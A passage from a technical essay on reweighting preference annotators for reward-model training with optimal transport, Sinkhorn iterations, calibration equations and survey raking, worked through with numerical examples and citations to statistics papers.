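$$\min_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} + \varepsilon\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j$$

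The extra term is smallest when the entries are equal, so a larger $\varepsilon$ gives a more even plan. Setting the derivative with respect to $P_{ij}$ to zero gives $C_{ij} + \varepsilon(\log P_{ij} + 1) = g_j$, where $g_j$ is a constant that makes column $j$ add up correctly. Solving for $P_{ij}$ and adding up its row gives

$$P_{ij} = b_j\,\frac{e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}}{\sum_k e^{-C_{kj}/\varepsilon}}, \qquad w_i = \sum_j P_{ij}$$

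The fraction is a softmax over annotators. It depends only on the ratio of cost to $\varepsilon$, so a value such as $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the costs.

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an annotator from the other group has $e^{-2} = 0.135$ times the weight of one from the target's own group. For target B, the denominator is 2 + 8 × 0.135 = 3.08, so the two B annotators receive 2/3.08 = 65% of the weight and the eight A annotators receive the rest. For target A, the denominator is 8.27, and the B annotators receive 3%. In total, group B gets 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.34 of the weight instead of 0.50. The estimate is 0.56, so just over half of the original bias remains.

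| $\varepsilon$ | Each A annotator | Each B annotator | Group B in total | Estimate | Lead of response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.066 | 0.234 | 0.47 | 0.513 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.170 | 0.34 | 0.564 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.122 | 0.24 | 0.602 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.21 | 0.615 | 0.47 |
| very large | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.620 | 0.49 |

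With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier examples, a mistaken lead of 0.26 raises the language model's odds of giving response 1 about 13-fold.

A given $\varepsilon$ does more damage when the minority is smaller. If the pool had 98 A annotators and two B annotators, the A annotators would count as 13 people in target B's denominator, compared with two for the B annotators. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, group B would end up with 0.07 of the weight instead of 0.50. A developer therefore can't assume that a value of $\varepsilon$ that worked on a fairly balanced pool will work on a lopsided one.

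Hiring more annotators in the same proportions changes none of these figures. Burman and colleagues prove more generally that the bias from a fixed $\varepsilon$ does not shrink as the sample size grows.

### The Sinkhorn algorithm

Most software for regularised transport keeps both margins fixed. The solution then has a constant for each row as well as for each column, and Peyré shows that it must take the form

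$$P_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j, \qquad K_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$$

Only the $n$ numbers $u_i$ and the $m$ numbers $v_j$ are unknown. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them as follows:

1. Compute the table $K$ and set every $v_j$ to 1.
2. Fix the rows: set $u_i = a_i / \sum_j K_{ij}v_j$, so that each annotator's row sums to $a_i$.
3. Fix the columns: set $v_j = b_j / \sum_i K_{ij}u_i$, so that each cell's column sums to $b_j$. This usually spoils the rows.
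4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the rows are close enough to $a_i$ after the columns have been fixed.

Here is what happens in the example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and equal starting weights.

| After | Each A annotator | Each B annotator | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows, round 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.728 | 0.272 |
| Columns, round 1 | 0.082 | 0.170 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Rows, round 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.597 | 0.403 |
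| Columns, round 2 | 0.095 | 0.122 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Rows, round 3 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| Columns, round 3 | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

After the columns are fixed in round 1, the annotators have the weights 0.082 and 0.170 from the free-source plan, because fixing the columns when all the $u_i$ are equal is the softmax formula. *On the Wasserstein Gradient Flow Interpretation of Drifting Models* (2026) also treats a softmax down the columns as $K$ divided by its column sums. A regularised free-source plan therefore needs only a single pass.

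Each further round undoes more of the correction. Group B's total weight falls from 0.34 to 0.24 to 0.21, and at convergence it is back at 0.20. The imputed rates settle at 0.695 for target A and 0.545 for target B, with a mean of 0.62. If you pass equal annotator weights to a standard Sinkhorn routine and read off the row sums, you will get the equal weights back.

Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. Peyré remarks that a moderate number of rounds is enough for many applications because they don't need a precise optimum. In reweighting, though, the weights after a few rounds would depend on when the program happened to stop, which is hard to defend as a way of deciding how much influence a group should have.

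The algorithm converges. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) proves this by treating each step as a projection, first onto the tables with the right row sums and then onto those with the right column sums. Raking, which survey statisticians use to adjust to one trait after another, alternates in much the same way. Each round takes on the order of $n \times m$ multiplications, about five million for 1,000 annotators and 5,000 cells, and graphics processors handle these well. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give sharper plans but need more rounds, and they can also cause numerical problems. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a cost of 1 becomes $e^{-1000}$, which a computer rounds to zero unless the program works with logarithms.

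### Choosing the weights to match the target directly

Dunipace's method, Causal Optimal Transport, looks for the weights that bring the weighted pool as close as possible to the target. $\text{OT}_\lambda(w, b)$ is the lowest value of the regularised objective when the row sums are $w$ and the column sums are $b$. Here $\lambda$ is Dunipace's symbol for the penalty's strength and plays the same role as $\varepsilon$. Simply choosing $w$ to minimise $\text{OT}_\lambda(w, b)$ gives the regularised free-source plan again, with its weight of 0.34 for group B, because minimising over both the plan and its row sums is the same as having no row constraint. *Estimating Long-term Heterogeneous Dose-response Curve* (2024) defines optimal transport weighting in a similar way, by minimising the transport distance to an equally weighted target sample. Without regularisation, this minimisation gives the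 nearest-annotator rule.

The trouble is that blurring makes a perfect match look imperfect. With $\lambda > 0$, moving a distribution onto itself isn't free, and a somewhat too even set of weights can score better than the right one. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts the cost of moving each distribution onto itself:

$$S_\lambda(w,b) = \text{OT}_\lambda(w,b) - \tfrac12\text{OT}_\lambda(w,w) - \tfrac12\text{OT}_\lambda(b,b), \qquad w_{\text{COT}} = \arg\min_w S_\lambda(w,b)$$

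Here $w$ ranges over non-negative weights that sum to 1. Under mild conditions on the cost, the divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the example, it reaches zero only when group B has half the weight. The estimate is therefore 0.50 at every positive $\lambda$, whereas the free-source plan gave 0.56 at $\lambda = 0.5$. Even a very large $\lambda$ doesn't flatten the weights. The divergence then approaches half the energy distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, which statisticians already use for weighting.

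In Dunipace's setting, the patients who received one treatment correspond to the annotators, and the target is usually the full sample of patients. The method also works with a separate target sample, as long as the two samples overlap. Dunipace proves three theorems about the method.

The first concerns traits alone. The weighted pool converges to the target distribution as the samples grow, provided that every kind of person in the target also occurs in the pool, the cost function is smooth, the traits don't have heavy tails and $\lambda$ does not fall to zero too fast. The expected excess in regularised transport cost shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it halves when the sample quadruples. The weights therefore converge to the density ratio, and nobody has to model how people came to be in the pool. Convergence can still be slow in practice, because the constants multiplying $1/\sqrt{n}$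 can grow steeply as $\lambda$ shrinks or the number of traits increases.

The second theorem covers the labels. It assumes ignorability and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. It also makes the strong assumption that the divergence between the weighted pool and the target sample shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which Dunipace argues is plausible and reports seeing in practice. Given all three, the error of the weighted estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with the smallest variance that any regular method could achieve without further assumptions.

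An alternative to the premise is to balance chosen functions of the traits as well as the whole distribution. For example, a developer might require the weighted share of women to be within one percentage point of the population's, and set a similar tolerance for mean age. The theorem then holds if the expected label is a weighted sum of the chosen functions and the tolerances shrink quickly enough. For preference labels, the expected label would have to be such a sum on every prompt, and few developers could be confident of that.

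### Labels for individual people are much harder

The third theorem covers imputed labels. Dunipace takes weights that already match the target, computes a fixed-margin plan from them and averages labels along it, just as in the calculation that gave 0.54. Starting from corrected weights, the example gives the right answers of 0.70 for target A and 0.30 for target B. With $d$ continuous traits, the expected squared error of the imputed values is at most a constant times

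$$n^{-2/(2d' + 9)}, \qquad d' = \lceil 5d/4 \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Seven traits give $d' = 9$ and an exponent of −2/27. To halve the bound, $n$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{13.5}$, or about 11,600. A developer with 1,000 annotators would need 11.6 million. With one trait the factor is about 90, and with a dozen it is about 740,000. All of this is for the squared error. Halving the typical error with seven traits would take 134 million times as many people.

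This is an upper limit, so the real error may fall faster. It also applies only where preferences change gradually with the traits and the traits are continuous, like age, rather than categorical, like religion. Still, the slow rate reflects a real problem, because when people differ in seven ways at once, even the annotator nearest to a given person is rather far away.

A population average is much easier to estimate than individual labels, because overestimates for some people can offset underestimates for others. Averaging the imputed labels just gives the weighted mean of the actual labels, so imputation adds nothing to that estimate. A developer who wants a reward model for the whole population should therefore use the weights without the imputed labels. I would consider using the imputed labels only to model particular groups, but they are least reliable for that purpose.

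### From a table of traits to a weighted loss

Burman and colleagues describe their method as a fixed sequence of steps, listed in full below. Most of these steps also apply to annotators.

1. **List the traits.** Make a table with one row per annotator, and a second table with one row per target cell and its population share $b_j$. Both must use the same traits and the same categories. Leave the labels out, so that nobody can adjust the weights to get a preferred result.
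2. **Put the traits on a common scale.** Divide numerical traits by their standard deviation in the pool and code categories as zeros and ones. Otherwise a ten-year age gap, entered as 10, would outweigh any difference in religion, entered as 1.
3. **Compute the costs.** Squared distance is the usual choice. Jauslin and Tillé also suggest the Mahalanobis distance, which avoids counting the same difference twice when traits such as income and education are correlated. Multiplying a trait by a larger number makes mismatches on it more expensive, so this step contains a judgement about which traits matter.
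4. **Choose the regularisation.** Try several values of $\varepsilon$ relative to the typical cost. Dunipace's rule is to compute the weights for each value, resample the pool and the target many times, and keep the value whose weights stay closest to the target on average across the resamples.
5. **Compute the weights.** For a free-source plan, apply the softmax formula to each cell and add up each annotator's row to get $w_i$. To minimise the Sinkhorn divergence instead, alternate between evaluating it and adjusting the weights. Dunipace reports that this takes a few seconds for 1,000 observations.
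6. **Check the result.** Compare the weighted share of each trait, and of important combinations, with the population's. Look at the largest weights and at the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. It is 6.4 in the example, so the ten reweighted annotators give about the precision of six or seven equally weighted ones. A high value isn't reassuring by itself, since leaving the pool uncorrected gives the highest value of all.
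7. **Train the reward model.** Use the $w_i$ in the weighted loss introduced earlier, which divides each annotator's summed loss by $N_i$, the number of labels that person gave.

The division by $N_i$ matters because transport assigns weight to annotators rather than to labels. Suppose each B annotator in the example gave 100 labels and each A annotator gave 400. If every label carried its annotator's full weight, group B's share of the loss would be (2 × 0.25 × 100)/(2 × 0.25 × 100 + 8 × 0.0625 × 400) = 20%, the same as its share of the unweighted pool of annotators. With the division, its share is 50%, and the score gap that minimizes the reward model's loss on the comparison is zero.

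## When do transport weights remove the bias, and when do they fail?

Transport weights gave the exact answer in the two-group example because the pool included both groups and annotators chose as other members of their group would. A real pool may lack some groups entirely, and paid annotators may judge text differently from other people of the same age, education and religion. These failures cause separate errors, which can add up or partly cancel.

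### Two sources of error

Take one comparison. Let $m(z)$ be the fraction of people with traits $z$ in the target population who prefer the first response, and $\tilde m(z)$ the fraction of annotators with those traits who do. If the weights sum to one, the expected error of the weighted estimate is

$$\sum_i w_i \tilde m(z_i) - \sum_j b_j m(z_j) = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i m(z_i) - \sum_j b_j m(z_j)}_{\text{mismatch in traits}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i\big[\tilde m(z_i) - m(z_i)\big]}_{\text{annotators unlike their peers}}$$

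The first part is zero if the weighted pool has the same mix of traits as the population. The second is zero if annotators label the way other people with the same traits would, a condition called ignorability.

Chattopadhyay, Cohn and Zubizarreta (2022), in *One-step weighting to generalize and transport treatment effect estimates*, assume a version of ignorability for medical studies and show that the remaining bias is exactly the first part. This bias depends on the traits only through $m$, so weights that give $m$ the right average remove the mismatch error even if the traits still differ. But a developer uses one set of weights for thousands of comparisons, each with its own $m$, so matching the traits themselves is safer.

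### A ceiling on the mismatch error

The remaining transport distance limits how large the first part can be. Suppose that preferences change by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$ between people's traits, and let $P$ be any plan with row sums $w_i$ and column sums $b_j$. Then

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i m(z_i) - \sum_j b_j m(z_j)\Big| = \Big|\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\big[m(z_i)-m(z_j)\big]\Big| \le L\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,d(z_i,z_j)$$

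The transport plan with the smallest average distance gives the smallest upper bound on the bias, which is $L$ times the Wasserstein distance between the weighted pool and the population. This is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound. By the same theorem, some pattern of preferences with steepness $L$ reaches this bound, so no smaller bound holds for all such patterns.

In the two-group example, 70% of group A and 30% of group B prefer response 1, and the groups are a distance of 1 apart, so $L = 0.4$. The unweighted pool is 0.3 away from the population, so the ceiling is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the original bias. A free-source plan with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives group B 0.34 of the weight instead of its population share of 0.50. The remaining distance is 0.16 and the ceiling is 0.064, which again equals the actual error.

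A developer can get a valid upper bound by averaging the distance over the transport plan that produced the weights. If the plan used squared distances, the square root of the average squared distance is also valid, because it is never smaller than the average distance.

The difficulty with the bound is $L$, which is near zero for requests to fix a spreadsheet but may be large for questions about religion. $L$ also depends on how the developer scaled the traits. If religion adds little to the distance but strongly affects preferences, $L$ is very large and the bound is almost uninformative.

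The bound is most useful when there are too many traits for exact matching. Twelve yes-or-no traits define 4,096 kinds of people. Suppose all are equally common and a developer recruits 1,000 annotators at random. Only 22% of the population would match an annotator on every trait, but another 74% would match one on all but a single trait. On average, a person would differ from the nearest annotator by 0.82 traits. If changing one trait moves preferences by at most 5 percentage points, matching each person to the nearest annotator leaves a mismatch error of at most 4.1 points. The error would usually be smaller, since mismatches in opposite directions offset each other. Still, on an evenly divided comparison with $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 4.1 points would multiply the language model's odds of giving one response over the other by about five.

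### When the pool has nobody of a kind

Overlap requires every kind of person in the target population to occur in the pool. The reverse isn't necessary for removing the mismatch, because annotators who resemble nobody in the population can get a weight of zero. Here is a pool without overlap:

| Age | Share of population | Share of pool | Prefer response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 75% | 95% | 60% |
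| 65–74 | 15% | 5% | 40% |
| 75 and over | 10% | 0% | 30% |

The population rate is 54%, and the annotator pool's rate is 59%. An unregularised free-source plan gives the oldest group's weight to the annotators aged 65–74, who then hold 25% of the total. The resulting estimate is 55%, an error of 1 point. The plan moves a tenth of the weight by one age band, and the steepest change between neighbouring bands is 20 points, so the bound on the error is 2 points.

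The substitution is harmless if people over 75 make the same choices as people aged 65–74, and nearly harmless if their choices differ a little. The developer can't check this from the labels in the pool. Suppose the comparison concerns compulsory driving tests for people over 75, and 90% of that group prefer response 1. The population rate is then 60%. The weighted estimate is still 55%, so transport has increased the error from 1 point to 5.

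The software may not warn that part of the population has no counterpart among the annotators, because a nearest annotator always exists. The average distance here is only 0.1 age bands even though a tenth of the population has none, so the longest moves in the plan are worth checking as well as the average. If the pool in the two-group example contained only group A, every set of weights would give an estimate of 0.70, when the truth is 0.50.

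### Changing the target for some traits

When the pool does not cover the whole population, a developer can instead limit the target to the people it does cover. In the table, leaving out people over 75 gives an estimate of 57%, which is exactly right for people under 75 but further from the figure for the whole population than the 55% from transport.

*Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (Barnard, Huling and Wolfson, 2025) proposes a less drastic way to compare treated and untreated patients. The method matches most traits to the target population. For traits that lack overlap, it requires only that the two treatment groups match each other, so the average of those traits may differ from the target population's.

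One of their examples concerns a trial in Camden, New Jersey, of intensive follow-up for people who use a lot of health care. They used it to estimate the programme's effect on hospital readmissions among patients at an academic health centre in the Midwest. Of the trial's 781 usable patients, 84.9% were non-white, compared with 13.6% of the 1,305 patients in the target group. Weights that matched all 21 traits existed for the original data, but not for many of the resampled datasets that the researchers used to measure uncertainty. Relaxing the requirement on race gave much narrower confidence intervals, but the resulting estimate describes a population that is about 80% non-white. The estimated effect also changed from fewer readmissions to more, although all the intervals included zero.

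The estimate still holds for the original target if race doesn't change the effect of the programme. Race may affect how often people return to hospital, as long as it does so by the same amount with and without the programme, because that amount cancels out when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's.

This does not carry over to preference labels, because a label frequency is a single average, with no second group to subtract. Relaxing the match on a trait is harmless only if that trait has no effect on the preference once the other traits match. Otherwise the reward model learns the preferences of a modified population, for example one with the country's mix of education and religion but an age mix closer to the pool's. That may be acceptable if the developer discloses it.

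Barnard and colleagues also tested two rules for choosing which traits to relax. The first picks the traits that best predict which treatment a patient received, and the second picks those that seem to change the treatment effect least. In their simulations, the second rule tended to do better with 20 traits and the first with 100. For annotators, the first rule would relax the traits that most separate the pool from the population, and the second would relax those that matter least to preferences. The first rule uses only the traits, but the second requires looking at the labels, which would let a developer pick the population that gives a convenient answer.

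### A bias that more annotators cannot remove

Even with full overlap, entropic regularisation leaves the mismatch seen in the two-group example, however large the pool. Burman and colleagues work out its size for squared distance and continuous traits. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the traits in the pool and the population, and let $r = q/p$ be the density ratio, which is the ideal weight. A regularised free-source plan produces the weight

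$$r_\varepsilon(z) = r(z) + \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\left\{\Delta r(z) - r(z)\frac{\Delta p(z)}{p(z)}\right\} + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

where $\Delta$ adds up the second derivatives with respect to each trait. The plan in effect smooths the pool's density, divides the population's density by it and smooths the result again, which blurs the peaks and troughs of the ideal weight. The number of annotators appears nowhere in the formula, so a larger pool only brings the computed weights closer to $r_\varepsilon$.

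Suppose that age is the only trait, that it follows a normal distribution with the same spread in the pool and the population, and that the population is one standard deviation older on average. The weights then raise the pool's mean age by $1/(1+\varepsilon/2)$ standard deviations, which is 0.8 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If the rate of preferring response 1 falls by 10 percentage points per standard deviation of age, the original error of 10 points shrinks to 2, and adding more annotators does not reduce it further. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error shrinks to about half a point.

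Reducing $\varepsilon$ shrinks the error in the weights more slowly near the edges of the trait range, such as among the oldest annotators. Burman and colleagues find that these edges generally make the typical error proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\varepsilon$ must fall by a factor of 16 to halve the error. A very small $\varepsilon$ also brings back the unstable weights that regularisation was meant to prevent.

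Burman and colleagues remove the bias by adding calibration equations to the transport problem. They call the method RICOT, for Riesz-calibrated optimal transport. The developer picks functions $h_1, \dots, h_J$ of the traits, such as an indicator for being a woman, age and age squared, and requires the weighted pool to have the population's average of each:

$$\sum_i w_i\, h_k(z_i) = \sum_j b_j\, h_k(z_j), \qquad k = 1, \dots, J$$

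The solution multiplies each transport weight by $e^{\theta_1 h_1(z_i) + \dots + \theta_J h_J(z_i)}$, with $\theta_k$ chosen so that the equations hold. The weights stay positive, and a tiny transport weight stays small unless the multiplier is very large. In the two-group example, one equation for group B's share is enough. It raises that share from 0.34 to 0.50, so the estimate is 0.50 at any $\varepsilon$.

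Balancing a fixed list of functions removes the mismatch error only when $m$ is a weighted sum of the functions on it, as with Dunipace's method. For example, matching mean age is enough if preferences change steadily with age, but not if the young and the old agree with each other and disagree with the middle-aged. Burman and colleagues prove that, with $\varepsilon$ fixed, the weights converge to the density ratio if the number of equations grows with the sample at a suitable rate. The Sinkhorn divergence is another way to correct for the blurring.

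Calibration can also reveal some failures of overlap. If the population's mean age is 52 and no annotator is over 50, no set of positive weights can satisfy the equation, so the program has no solution. But a solution can exist even when the pool is missing part of the population. In the age table, giving the 65–74 group 35% of the weight matches the population's average age band, even though the pool has nobody over 75.

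### What the simulations measured

Burman and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials with three traits, running each of 960 configurations 500 times. They compared it with weights from a logistic regression that predicts whether a person belongs to the trial or the target. Both methods also used a model that predicts outcomes from traits. This gives some protection against bias, because the remaining bias is the average product of the errors in the weights and the outcome model, so it vanishes if either is correct.

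The methods differed most when both the logistic regression and the outcome model had the wrong form. In one test, with 2,000 trial patients and ten calibration equations, the logistic version was off by 6.0 percentage points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 2.2% of runs. The calibrated transport version was off by 0.1 points, and its intervals contained the true value in 94.2% of runs. In another test where both models were wrong, the intervals contained the true value in 88.0% of runs for the logistic version and 94.6% for calibrated transport. When the logistic regression had the right form, calibrated transport was no less biased than the logistic version.

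None of the estimators used transport without calibration, so the simulations don't show how much of the improvement came from the calibration equations. The closest evidence comes from varying the number of equations. With four, the intervals contained the truth in 82% of runs in the first of those tests and 56% in the second. With 20, they did so in 95% and 96%, which suggests that transport alone would not have been enough. More equations aren't always better, though, because with 20 equations and only 500 patients, the program failed to satisfy them in 45% of configurations.

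Weaker overlap increased the bias of both methods, from 0.1 to 0.8 points for calibrated transport and from 1.1 to 5.2 points for the logistic version. The effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 for the calibrated weights but only from 899 to 644 for the logistic weights, so using it to choose between the methods would have favored the more biased one. The logistic weights stayed even because the regression had missed much of the difference between the two populations.

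The researchers also applied their method to a treatment for a rare heart disease. Using weights alone, without the outcome model, they estimated that the treatment reduced deaths over 30 months by 57.8 percentage points with calibrated transport and 47.6 with logistic weights, compared with 33.4 without adjustment. Nobody knows the true figure for these patients, so the results show only that the choice of weights can change the estimate a lot. Pfizer supported the work and employs two of the four researchers.

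### When annotators differ from their peers

No choice of $\varepsilon$ and no calibration equation for recorded traits addresses the second part of the error. Return to the pool that is 80% group A, in a population that is half A and half B, but suppose that the annotators are unlike the rest of their groups:

| | Population | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, prefer response 1 | 70% | 50% |
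| Group B, prefer response 1 | 30% | 70% |

The true value is still 0.50. The unweighted pool gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. Perfect weights give 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60, so the error rises from 0.04 to 0.10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the language model's odds of giving response 1 over response 2 should stay the same, but they rise to about 5 times their starting value without the weights and about 58 times with them.

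Before weighting, the mismatch in traits contributes +0.12 and the annotators' difference from their peers contributes −0.08, so the two largely cancel, leaving an error of +0.04. Weighting removes the first error but changes the second to +0.10, because it gives more influence to the B annotators, who are the least like their group. Every check on the weights would still pass, since the weighted pool has exactly the right share of each group.

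The reversal in this example is extreme, but smaller differences are likely. Annotators choose this work and may be more used to chatbots than others of their age and education. Developers also screen them and tell them what counts as a good answer. If developers tell annotators to prefer cautious answers, a religious 60-year-old annotator's labels reflect that instruction as well as the views of religious 60-year-olds.

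Election polls show how hard it is to remove bias by weighting on recorded traits. Hartman and Huang (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, recount that many American polls in 2016 went wrong because their weights left out education or its interaction with race. Many pollsters then added these, yet the national polls of 2020 were among the most biased in 40 years. A review by other researchers found that the problems of 2016 didn't explain the new errors, which probably came from traits the pollsters hadn't recorded. Pollsters can check their estimates against election results, but there is no comparable record of what a population wants from a chatbot.

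### How strong would an unrecorded trait have to be?

Ignorability can't be tested with the pool's labels alone, but a developer can ask how badly it would have to fail to overturn a result. Hartman and Huang compare the weights in use, $w$, with the ideal weights that would also account for the unrecorded trait. If both sets average 1, the bias is

$$\text{bias} = \rho\,\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(y)\,\operatorname{var}(w)\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}$$

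Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that the actual weights miss, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the labels $y$ and the error in the weights. The developer can calculate the two variances but has to guess $R^2$ and $\rho$. A trait causes bias only if it affects both who is in the pool and what they prefer. If either effect is missing, $R^2$ or $\rho$ is zero.

A single number, the robustness value, gives the strength at which the bias would move the estimate $\hat p$ to a threshold $p_0$ when $R^2$ and $\rho^2$ are equal:

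$$RV = \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{a^2+4a}-a\Big), \qquad a = \frac{(\hat p-p_0)^2}{\operatorname{var}(y)\,\operatorname{var}(w)}$$

In the last example, the weighted estimate is 0.60, and the natural threshold is 0.50, where the majority changes. The variance of the labels is 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248. The weights are 0.625 for each A annotator and 2.5 for each B annotator, and their overall variance is 0.5625. These figures give $a = 0.072$ and a robustness value of 0.23. An unrecorded trait that accounted for 23% of the variation in both the ideal weights and the labels would erase the majority.

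The majority in this example really is false, even though that sounds like a lot. If the unrecorded trait is the outlook that decides people's choice, the ideal weights would have to more than double the influence of the few B annotators who prefer response 2. The actual weights miss 64% of the variation in the ideal ones, but the part they miss has a correlation of only 0.20 with the labels, which corresponds to 4% of the labels' variation. The trait's link to pool membership was strong enough to make up for its weak link to preferences. Hartman and Huang therefore recommend plotting the bias for all combinations of $R^2$ and $\rho$ instead of relying on the robustness value.

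They also compare omitted traits with recorded ones, by leaving out a recorded trait, recomputing the weights and measuring the change. Weighting moved polls in Michigan and North Carolina towards the election result, but only the Michigan prediction was hard to overturn. In a poll of 770 Michigan voters in October 2020, weighting reduced Joe Biden's lead from 7.3 points to 4.6, and he won the state by 2.8. The robustness value was 0.11, and an omitted trait would have had to be more than twice as strong as party identification to put Donald Trump ahead. In North Carolina, weighting turned a Biden lead of 0.7 points into a Trump lead of 0.4, and Trump won by about 1.4. The robustness value there was 0.01, and an omitted trait 30% as strong as party identification would have reversed the prediction.

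Party identification is a demanding yardstick because it strongly predicts votes. Age and education predict chatbot preferences poorly, so even an ordinary unrecorded trait could be several times as strong as either. Hartman and Huang warn that a result can look robust merely because the traits used for comparison are weak. For annotators, an attitude that directly concerns the responses would be a better yardstick.

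The population share of people with such attitudes is often unknown. Hartman and Huang assume a share, compute the weights with the extra trait, and repeat this over the plausible range. When they did this for interest in the election, the Michigan estimate hardly moved, even as the assumed share varied from 0% to 100%. A developer could do the same with a preference for short answers. If the favoured response stays the same over the whole range, the unknown share doesn't matter for that comparison.

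These calculations need many labels on the same question, but developers often collect only one per comparison, so it would make sense to have the whole pool judge a small shared set of contested prompts. Giving the same prompts to a random sample of the population would test ignorability more directly.

### From patients to annotators

Burman and colleagues estimate a difference between treated and untreated outcomes. They observe the treated outcomes in the target population, so they need the trial only for the untreated outcomes. Only the half of their theory that covers untreated outcomes applies to annotators, whose labels stand in for those of people who were not asked.

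Some of their conditions hold more easily for preference labels. Their theory assumes a limit on how extreme outcomes can be, which labels of 0 or 1 always meet. They also rely on patients being randomly assigned to treatment. The closest equivalent is randomly assigning prompts to annotators, which a developer can arrange. This condition fails if annotators choose their own tasks or write their own prompts, as the participants in PRISM did, because the people who judge a topic may then differ from others with the same traits.

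For annotators, ignorability takes the place of the assumption that untreated patients with the same traits respond alike in the trial and the target. That assumption is uncertain in medicine, and Burman and colleagues call the lack of a formal sensitivity analysis for it the most important gap in their work. Ignorability seems even more doubtful for annotators, because an employer's instructions can affect their labels but not a blood test. The overlap requirement applies unchanged. Like plain transport, Burman and colleagues' method can't supply the views of people who are missing from the pool.

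The mathematics also assumes continuous traits and smooth densities, so the formula for the regularisation bias doesn't apply to categories such as religion or country of birth. The two-group example shows that the bias still occurs with categories. Calibration equations suit categories well, since each equation fixes one group's share. But the convergence result requires more smoothness as the number of traits grows. With a dozen continuous traits, the relevant function would need more than six derivatives, which nobody could verify for human preferences.

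The sample size in these results is the number of independent people, so 10,000 labels from one annotator count as a sample of one. For the weights to converge, $J^2\log J$, where $J$ is the number of equations, has to be small compared with the number of people in the smaller of the two samples. With ten equations it is 230, which is reasonable for a pool of several thousand. With four it is 22, already more than half the size of a pool like OpenAI's 40 contractors.

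## Is transport better than ordinary survey weighting or new labels?

Pollsters have long had the same problem, because their volunteers rarely resemble the electorate. Most of their standard weighting methods need less data than transport does. With a few traits and enough people in every group, transport gives the same weights as the simplest of these methods. The weights differ when groups are empty or traits take many values, but in polls the choice of method has mattered less than the choice of traits to weight by.

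### Post-stratification and raking

Post-stratification weights each group by its population share divided by its pool share. Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020), in *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting*, give the example of a sample of four women and six men from a population that is half female. Each woman gets a weight of 0.125 and each man 0.083, so each sex holds half the total weight. Hartman, Hazlett and Sterbenz (2021), in *kpop*, note that if every group in the population appears in the sample, post-stratification assumes only ignorability and nothing about how traits combine.

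With several traits, the groups are combinations of traits, and many of them are small. Here is a pool with two traits:

| | Population | Pool | Prefer response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, degree | 40% | 64% | 80% |
| Younger, no degree | 10% | 16% | 40% |
| Older, degree | 10% | 16% | 40% |
| Older, no degree | 40% | 4% | 40% |

The population rate is 56%, and the pool's is 66%. Post-stratification gives exactly 56%, but each older annotator without a degree counts ten times.

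Raking needs only the population share of each category: here, that half the population is younger and half has a degree. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, call it the most prevalent weighting method for opinion surveys. It fixes one trait at a time:

1. Younger people are 80% of the pool and should be 50%, so multiply their weights by 0.625 and older people's by 2.5. The four groups now hold 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%.
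2. Graduates now hold 80% and should hold 50%, so multiply their weights by 0.625 and everyone else's by 2.5. Each group now holds 25%.
3. Check age again. It is still evenly split, so stop. Otherwise, repeat.

The raked estimate is 50%, 6 points too low, even though age and education each match the population exactly. *Bayes-raking* (Si and Zhou, 2019) explains that raking preserves the association between traits in the sample. In this pool age and education are unrelated, but in the population most younger people have degrees and most older people don't. Raking would still give the right answer if age and education each shifted preferences by a fixed amount, but here only the combination of youth and a degree matters.

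The usual remedy is to also rake on pairs of traits, as Mercer and colleagues did for demographics. With only two traits, raking on pairs is the same as post-stratification. Twelve yes-or-no traits have 66 pairs, which are much easier to handle than their 4,096 combinations.

Empty groups are a worse problem. Suppose the pool has no older people without a degree, and older graduates make up 20% of it. Raking only multiplies existing weights, so an empty group stays empty. Older graduates then have to represent the whole older half of the population. That also fills the entire share for graduates, so the weight of younger graduates shrinks towards zero, and the estimate approaches 40%. The weighted pool matches the population on both traits, but younger graduates, who are 64% of the pool, count for almost nothing, and the estimate rests on two groups that make up a fifth of the population.

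A free-source plan would instead give the missing group's weight to older graduates and younger non-graduates, who each differ from it in one trait. The estimate would then be 56%, which is correct because the missing group happens to have the same preferences as those two groups. If only 20% of the missing group preferred response 1, the population rate would be 48%, so the transport estimate would be 8 points too high and the raking estimate 8 points too low.

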